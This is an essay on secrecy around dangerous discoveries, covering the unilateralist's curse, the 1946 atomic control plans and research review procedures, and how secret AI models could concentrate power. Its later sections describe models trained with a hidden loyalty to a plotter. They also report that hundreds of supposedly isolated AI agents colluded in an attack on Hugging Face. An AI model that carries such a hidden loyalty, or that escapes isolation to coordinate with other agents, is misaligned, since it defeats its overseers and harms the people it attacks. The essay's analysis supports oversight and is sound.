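When several groups make the same dangerous discovery, it stays secret only if all of them keep quiet. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this leads to too much publication even when everyone means well.

Suppose that 20 independent groups each learn how to make a dangerous virus, and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each group has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the method safe to publish. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64 per cent.

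If each of N groups independently has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Bostrom and colleagues derive p from a simple model in which each group's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single group has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking publication would be beneficial. With four groups, the chance of publication rises to about 50 per cent, because it happens whenever the most optimistic group is in favour, whatever the average opinion. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

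The 64 per cent figure holds only if the groups err independently. If all 20 rely on the same mistaken study, they will tend to be wrong together, and if their errors coincide completely, the chance of release stays at 5 per cent. Real groups read the same journals and attend the same conferences, so 64 per cent is probably too high for most cases. But the chance of release still rises with the number of groups. In 1939 Szilard had persuaded physicists in several countries to support delaying publication, but one group in Paris refused, and that was enough to end the plan.

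Bostrom and colleagues also give the older example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them before 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a few dozen at most for hunting. He reportedly said they could do little harm, but their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

### When anyone can block

The same arithmetic applies when any one of many people can stop something. Suppose publishing a vaccine study would be beneficial, but 20 groups can each veto it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the study dangerous. The chance that at least one blocks it is again about 64 per cent. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can similarly veto a resolution that the others support.

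Adding reviewers doesn't always make a system better. If a paper needs separate approval from its author's employer, the funder, the journal, an expert board and a ministry, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, together they will block about 23 per cent of harmless papers. If the five voted instead, they would block far fewer.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They could share their evidence and try to agree, but this may be impossible if sharing the evidence is the dangerous step.

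Scientists could also correct their own judgement. A scientist who wants to publish can imagine that everyone else in her position has decided against it, and ask what this suggests about her own estimate. In one example, a scientist who alone can act should go ahead whenever she estimates the benefit to be above zero. If two people can act, each should go ahead only if her estimate is at least 0.54. If four can, the estimate should be at least 1, which is as large as a typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse does not apply to all decision-makers as such. But few people could do this calculation for a real virus, because nobody knows how large the errors are or how many other laboratories have the result.

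The simplest approach is for each person to keep her own opinion but let the group decide what to do. She could follow existing laws and customs, or support a majority vote. In the example of the 20 groups, a vote would go wrong only if at least 11 made the same mistake, and the chance of this is less than one in a billion if their errors are independent. If a vote is impossible, each group could predict how it would have gone and act accordingly. Researchers can also create a procedure when none exists. In mid-1974 American biologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and did not resume them until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, had agreed on safety guidelines the following February.

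Who should vote is less obvious. Counting only the groups able to do the work favours optimists, because people who thought it too dangerous may have stopped before they acquired the ability. Kate Adamala, for example, gave up her work towards a mirror cell, so she might have no vote on whether to make one. National laws also leave the problem unsolved between countries, because one country can still allow what all the others forbid.

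The most serious objection to the principle of conformity concerns whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not, so under the principle he would probably have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not clear the principle would have done more good than harm in the past, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. But they suggest that people may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the others, and that Ellsberg's case might look different if the imagined vote included the public.

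The last reply seems the best. Ellsberg's colleagues worked for the government whose conduct the documents exposed, so they were poor judges of whether the public should see them. A virologist's colleagues don't usually have that conflict of interest. The principle is therefore more convincing when applied to a method of making a weapon than to evidence of official wrongdoing.

### The international plans of 1946

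The first serious attempt to put dangerous knowledge under international control began in January 1946, when a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity system, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, was its best-known physicist. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

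The consultants first considered letting each country develop atomic energy while inspectors checked that nobody was making bombs. They rejected this because much of the work is the same for producing energy and making bombs. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Able scientists would not want a job so dreary, and inspectors who did no research of their own might not recognise a new kind of factory.

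They proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations do all the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines, and own the plants that made bomb material. It would also have the only legal programme of research on atomic explosives, so that it would always know at least as much as anyone who cheated. Countries and private laboratories could do other research, make medical isotopes and run safer reactors under licence.

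This would have made violations much easier to spot. With only the Authority legally allowed to mine uranium, inspectors who found anyone else's mine would not have needed to work out what the ore was for. The plants would have been spread among countries, and a government that seized one would have warned everyone else of its intentions.

Barnard and colleagues wanted the United States to reveal what it knew in stages. It would first release enough theory for other governments to judge the plan, then most of the remaining science once the Authority existed, then industrial methods, and finally the design of the bomb. Acheson's committee, which included General Groves, estimated that the first release might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year effort to build a bomb by up to a year. They accepted this risk because they expected the American monopoly to end anyway.

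President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations that June. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, Baruch added fixed penalties for violations and insisted that no country could use its veto to escape them. The original report had avoided both subjects. Baruch had a good reason, since a permanent member of the Security Council could otherwise block its own punishment. But the Soviet Union, which could expect to lose most votes, refused to give up the veto. It abstained in the vote on the plan on 31 December 1946, objecting that it did not prohibit the bomb. The Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

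The veto may not have been decisive. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The order of steps also favoured the United States, because the Authority had to begin with uranium deposits everywhere, including in the Soviet Union, while the original report left open how long America could keep making bombs.

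The 1946 plan relied on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. Its consultants recognised that control would be far harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement relies on AI chips in a similar way. It would allow large groups of chips only at monitored sites, so inspectors who found a hidden cluster wouldn't have to prove what it was for. But Scher and colleagues want to stop the most dangerous work, whereas the consultants wanted an international body to carry it out.

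Scher and colleagues would give power over the agreement to an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. They want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly. The choice of members is realistic, since the most powerful AI companies are in those two countries, but the council would answer mainly to two governments while restricting research everywhere. It could also deadlock if both have to agree.

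### The review procedure of July 2026

Laboratories can adopt better procedures without waiting for a treaty. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a procedure for alignment research in which no single researcher would decide whether to withhold something.

The lead researcher would sit on a committee with a safety reviewer who has no connection to the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. They would fill in a form with five parts:

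- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how likely this is and how much harm it would do;
- whether cutting details or controlling access would reduce the danger;
- how much to release, on a four-level scale from full publication to delayed release;
- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

If any part is missing, the committee has grounds to refuse the restriction. The committee then records its decision in a public log, leaving out the restricted material. Anyone can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A new committee then considers the case, and at least half its members must have taken no part in the first decision.

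This would be clearly better than a researcher quietly deciding for herself, but the committee meets only when someone wants to withhold material. A scientist who wrongly thinks her result is harmless can publish without asking anyone, so the procedure limits secrecy but does little about the unilateralist's curse. It would also need a rule that certain kinds of results go to the committee before publication.

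A company could use the procedure for research it already intends to publish. If the knowledge is proprietary, the company's own safety team may replace the outside subject expert, but claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe still need a named external reviewer. The company would have to name on the form a plausible way to misuse whatever it withheld, which could help outsiders tell whether it was withheld for safety or commercial reasons. But the wider proposal also allows limited disclosure for commercial confidentiality, so the log should state which reason applies.

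The harder problem is persuading companies to take part. Reviews take time, and a log entry might tip off competitors about a promising line of work. According to the proposal itself, a laboratory that adopted the rules alone would be at a disadvantage. Under the proposal, conferences would require the rules for important safety claims, funders would spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets on independent checks, and regulators and government buyers would write similar rules into their requirements. Conferences have the least power over companies, because a company that dislikes the conditions can stop submitting papers. Nobody has yet shown that the system works in practice.

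A state with military secrets could not use the public log in the same way. If American physicists had logged a restricted measurement on carbon in 1940, German scientists would have learned which experiment to repeat. Missing papers alone were enough to alert Flyorov. If the log named the people who signed, foreign spies would also know whom to approach. A government could instead keep a secret log and show it to judges or to legislators with clearance, but then the public would have to trust those judges or legislators to object when necessary.

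But many state secrets are less sensitive than a bomb measurement. The government had to give Protect Democracy an index of the AI records it withheld, which is close to the proposed log, and a judge can do the work of the appeal committee. A government can evidently publish this much about its review of AI models, but this one did so only after a lawsuit.

### A say for the people at risk

None of these arrangements necessarily includes the people who would be harmed if the decision were wrong. An epidemic can kill people who had no chance to object to the experiment that caused it and would have gained nothing from its success. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three people able to take an action favour it, while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. A vote among the three would approve the action, but it is hard to see why their technical ability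 should give them the right to decide.

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people made a similar demand by signing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developing it is safe. The statement did not specify whose public support would count. American voters could approve a project that people in other countries oppose. Indonesian officials had complained about this sort of exclusion when an American board wanted to withhold the bird flu results.

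The main practical objection is that people cannot debate a secret without learning something about it. A public vote on whether to publish a dangerous mutation would tell attackers that the mutation exists, and a well-informed vote might require describing it. NSABB members had a similar problem in 2012 because they had sworn to keep their discussions confidential.

The public often needs much less detail than an attacker does. The government published the Acheson-Lilienthal report to start a public discussion. The consultants who wrote it had left out some facts for security reasons, but they believed readers still had enough to judge their conclusions. Readers had to trust that the missing facts would not change those conclusions, but they could debate whether an international body should own uranium mines without knowing how to build a bomb.

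It is also easier to consult people before a discovery than after it. The public warning about mirror bacteria came early enough to allow this. A legislature can also decide in advance which kinds of experiment need approval, who should give it and how long a restriction may last, without discussing any particular virus or model. Consulting people in advance will not help with a discovery nobody expected. The people who make it will have to decide for everyone else whether to withhold it, at least for the first few days. The public can only set the rules they must follow and ask them to account for the decision later.

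## Secrecy and the concentration of power

The public can hold decision-makers accountable for a secret once it comes out only if it can still remove or punish them. With advanced AI, it might not be able to. A company or government that keeps a powerful model to itself can still use it every day, and some researchers fear that it could use the model to escape the checks provided by elections, courts and competitors.

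### From a secret model to unchecked power

The argument starts from the fact that a developer can withhold a model and still use it to write software, trade, plan and do research on the next model. Virologists, by contrast, gain no power over anyone when they leave a method out of a paper.

A capable enough model could also replace people whose cooperation a ruler now needs. A ruler who wants to arrest thousands of opponents relies on police, soldiers and clerks, and they can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet officials who were trying to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do most of this work, a would-be ruler would have less reason to fear that people would refuse. A company's chief executive would also have less reason to fear that employees would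 resign or leak information, as they can now.

If the model is secret, rivals do not know they need to prepare, courts cannot rule on conduct nobody has reported, and voters cannot punish it. A small group could therefore gain a lot of control before anyone else could object.

A secret bomb design is much less useful for concentrating power than a secret AI model. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but they did not help President Truman collect taxes or win votes, and his party lost both houses of Congress in 1946. A bomb can frighten another government only if that government knows about it. The owner of an AI model can use it to earn money and analyse intercepted messages without anyone outside noticing, and can spend the money on more computers.

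### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, developed this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report. They worry about heads of state and military officers as well as the leaders of AI companies. Such a person might replace staff with AI systems that obey only him, or have sole access to a model far better than any other at hacking or military planning. He might also have engineers train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would behave normally for other users until he needed it. If an army bought that model, it would unknowingly be arming a system loyal to him.

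In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) focus on internal deployment, making an AI system available only inside the organisation that developed it. All but one independent co-author work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In one of their scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually begin to use it for their own ends. Corporate wrongdoing usually requires employees to carry it out and leaves a paper trail, but this kind of misuse might require few people and leave little trace.

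They also think outsiders could miss the capability itself. A government may notice a huge data centre, but it could miss a company making rapid progress on its existing hardware by improving its algorithms. Their example assumes that better algorithms normally make training three times as efficient each year. If AI researchers raised that annual factor to nine, the company would achieve a threefold gain in half a year, since 9^(1/2) = 3.

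This would make a short lead much longer. A company that began four months ahead of a rival and kept up the faster pace for a year would finish 16 months ahead, measured at the rival's pace. But the rival would probably use AI for its research too, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow both companies.

Regulators may know little about any of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal duties mostly begin when a company releases a system to outsiders. Stix and colleagues, however, examined more than 20 enacted and proposed laws and found that most definitions of "deploy" were broad enough to include internal use. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, covers systems that a developer supplies "for own use". Even so, a regulator can't easily enforce such a law if it doesn't know the system exists.

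### Weak points in the argument

The weakest step is replacing people with AI. A model in a data centre depends on workers who keep the electricity running, and police can enter the building. A plotter might overcome these obstacles if soldiers already relied on his model to control their weapons. The army would then know about the model, though it might not know that the model was loyal to him.

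The plotter's lead might also be too short. Epoch AI estimated an average lead of four months over open-weight models, which is little time to take over a country unless research speeds up a great deal. Many employees would know something about the model, and any of them could talk.

A gradual gain in power is more plausible than a coup, because it requires no soldiers and perhaps no crime. A company could use a private model to beat competitors in one industry after another, and officials could come to depend on its advice. Stix and colleagues call this an unintentional seizure of power. In one respect it would be harder to stop than a coup, because no one might ever clearly break the rules.

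### Openness about code and about capabilities

If secrecy concentrates power, one possible remedy is to publish everything. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying in 2015 that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom agreed that openness about science and code would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits. But it would also narrow the gap between competitors, and a leading developer might then be unable to pause. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build once the rest of a system works. A developer with a two-month lead can't finish it without falling behind, possibly to a competitor that neglects safety. The same problem arises if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one.

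Openness might not keep small groups from winning. Large organisations have a big advantage if each developer has to invent everything itself, but if all of them share their ideas and only one insight is missing, a small team could be the one to find it. Bostrom also pointed out that a developer who can stop publishing at any time has not really committed to sharing. OpenAI, for example, later withheld even the size of GPT-4.

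Bostrom distinguished openness about a project's capabilities, goals and plans from openness about its code. A company could tell the public what its unreleased model can do, who is using it and for what purpose, while keeping the weights private. This would address much of the worry about concentrated power, because others would have time to respond. But Bostrom thought that news of a rival's progress could intensify the race, and that such disclosure would make it easier for a government to see when to take a project over.

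### Kantrowitz on the damage to institutions

Secrecy may also harm the organisation that practises it. The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argued this in *The Weapon of Openness*, claiming that in a long peacetime rivalry, an open society gains more from public criticism of its technology than its adversaries gain from reading about it.

His main reason is that secrecy makes it harder to correct what he called cherished errors, which powerful people want to keep because their prestige, careers or budgets depend on them. A critic in open science can attack such an error in a journal, but a critic in a secret project has to win an internal political battle against people who outrank him.

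Kantrowitz also thought that corruption spreads under secrecy because officials copy one another. They see colleagues use classification to hide waste or defeat a rival agency without being caught, and start doing the same. This takes time to spread, so he accepted that secrecy can work well in an emergency, when a new organisation recruits people who still have the habits of open science. That would explain why the wartime bomb project succeeded. For peacetime, he proposed separate, unclassified research on the questions the public has to decide. He pointed to academic cryptography, which gave early warning of weaknesses in codes that secret agencies might have overestimated.

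*Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the replies to it raise several objections. Kantrowitz gives few examples and fewer sources. Private companies routinely develop products in secret without obviously decaying. Szilard's campaign for secrecy may have helped the Manhattan Project. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it.

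Kantrowitz's argument answers the objection about companies, since he was concerned with work subject to neither public scrutiny nor "free marketplace control". Customers soon reject a bad product, no matter who was attached to the error behind it. Szilard's case also fits Kantrowitz's exception for emergencies. The NSA, founded in 1952, is a better counterexample because it had been secretive for decades. In Britain, mathematicians at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ invented a form of public-key encryption before Diffie and Hellman, but the agency made little use of it and revealed it only in 1997. So a long-established secret organisation can have excellent ideas, though it may leave them unused.

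One commenter on the post says the main uncertainty is whether the damage from secrecy keeps growing. If secrecy reduces an organisation's effectiveness by a constant tenth, a valuable secret can be worth keeping indefinitely, but if the loss grows every year, the organisation will eventually be better off without the secret. The commenter sees no dramatic decline in secretive American agencies between the 1950s and the 1980s, but nobody knows how well they would have done if they had worked openly.

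AI companies are most likely to cling to mistaken beliefs about safety. Bostrom observed that developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. A company quickly finds out if its model can't program, but it could believe for a long time that an unsafe model is safe. Competition might not correct this mistake, because customers may be satisfied until something goes wrong.

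### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Opponents of openness reply that distributing power widely also gives it to those who would use it worst. Bostrom developed this argument in 2019 with a thought experiment in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Most people would never do so, but some among billions would, and they would soon destroy cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* summarises his definition of devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

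Preventing this would require much stronger global governance and preventive policing. States do not currently have surveillance reliable enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. A state that acquired such surveillance would have the kind of coercive power More warned about in 2000. Bostrom recognised that such a system could serve a tyrant, and he analysed the trade-off without recommending that anyone build it.

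The weakest premise is that a technology this destructive will become this easy to use before anyone has a defence. No technology has done so yet, and novices in the 2025 laboratory trial still found it hard to make a virus. This is only limited reassurance, because the hypothesis is about what will happen eventually and requires only one such technology.

But even if Bostrom is right, his argument does not justify every kind of secrecy. His hypothesis is a good reason to restrict access to particular capabilities, such as help with designing a virus, but a much weaker reason to let the people who retain access hide what they do with it.

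### The case for a locked-down national project

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI to surpass people at most intellectual work within a few years and to give the leading country a decisive military advantage. He thought American companies guarded their models' weights and their methods so badly that the Chinese government could steal them. The United States would then lose its lead, he argued, and with it the time it needed to make such systems safe. He predicted that the US government would eventually run a national AI project, with the important research done in secure facilities.

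Aschenbrenner also answered the concentration argument. He argued that somebody will control the most powerful systems, and he preferred a government with a constitution, courts and a military chain of command to a private chief executive. This is a serious objection to leaving control to companies. Publishing the weights would not satisfy him either, because it would give the model to a hostile dictatorship.

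His argument depends heavily on the government's checks continuing to work inside a secret project. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because most members of Congress voted money for it without knowing what it was, and Vice President Truman learned the details only after Roosevelt's death made him president. Stix and colleagues think many of their concerns would remain if a government took over the companies. In one way they would get worse, because a company with a powerful model lacks an army and a police force, while a national project would put the model, the army and the police under one leader.

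Secrecy may also fail to preserve a lead. Wartime security did not keep Soviet spies out of Los Alamos, and a rival can catch up without stealing anything. A sudden silence from American laboratories could encourage a rival to try, as the missing physics papers encouraged Flyorov. Aschenbrenner's narrower claim about theft is much stronger, because a thief who copies the weights gets the finished product. But a company can protect the weights without hiding their existence or use from judges and legislators.

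### Checks on the people who keep the secret

Stix and colleagues propose that AI companies set rules on which employees may use an advanced internal model, appoint an internal board to oversee them, and share test results with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. This would make it harder for a few executives to abuse a model, but it would offer less protection against a president, who controls most of those agencies. Somebody outside both the company and the executive branch therefore also needs this information.

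Outside evaluators could be part of the answer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match this. The promises are too recent to have proved much. The best evidence that outsiders can help comes from the investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The public could hardly have learned this from Hugging Face alone. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident, and executives, unlike software agents, can hire lawyers and choose who investigates them. An evaluator looking for misconduct by executives would need access that those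 executives could not withdraw.

Whistleblowers can report what evaluators never see, but they may lose money or their jobs for doing so. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after her report. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him partly for sending its board a memo about poor security, which OpenAI denies. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids large AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks, and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protected employees are those responsible for assessing or managing such risks, so an engineer on another team may have to rely on older, more general laws.

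The same law requires these companies to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. The state can keep the summaries from the public, so the law is a working example of oversight without public disclosure. But its definition of catastrophe covers mass casualties and very large property damage, so a company that was quietly acquiring political power might have nothing to report.

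Legislators can also hear secrets in private, as the committees that oversee American intelligence agencies have done since the 1970s. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of one of these committees, knew that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls but was not free to tell voters. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed the collection to the public that June, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. A committee overseeing a secret AI project would therefore need the power to stop an activity or make it public, as well as the right to be briefed.

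Several parties could also control a model jointly. Engineers can split a cryptographic key into five shares so that any three will unlock the weights. If each holder independently has a 10 per cent chance of helping someone abuse the model, the chance that at least three will do so is slightly under 1 per cent. Legitimate work can also continue when two holders are unreachable. But if one leader appoints all five, they may all do as he asks, and the risk could be nearly as high as with a single holder. The company would also have to require three shares for each important use, since a leader who had unlocked the model once could otherwise use it however he liked.

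Since 2025, Anthropic has required two people to authorise access to its model weights. This helps stop a lone thief, but both people work for the same company. An approver from a court, legislature or foreign government would be more independent, but would also add delays and give spies another target.

Formal control can also fail when the people who do the work support the leader. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave. The threat worked because the company could not run without them. If AI systems had been doing most of the work, the board would have had less reason to give in. But if those systems had obeyed only Altman, the board might not have been able to remove him.
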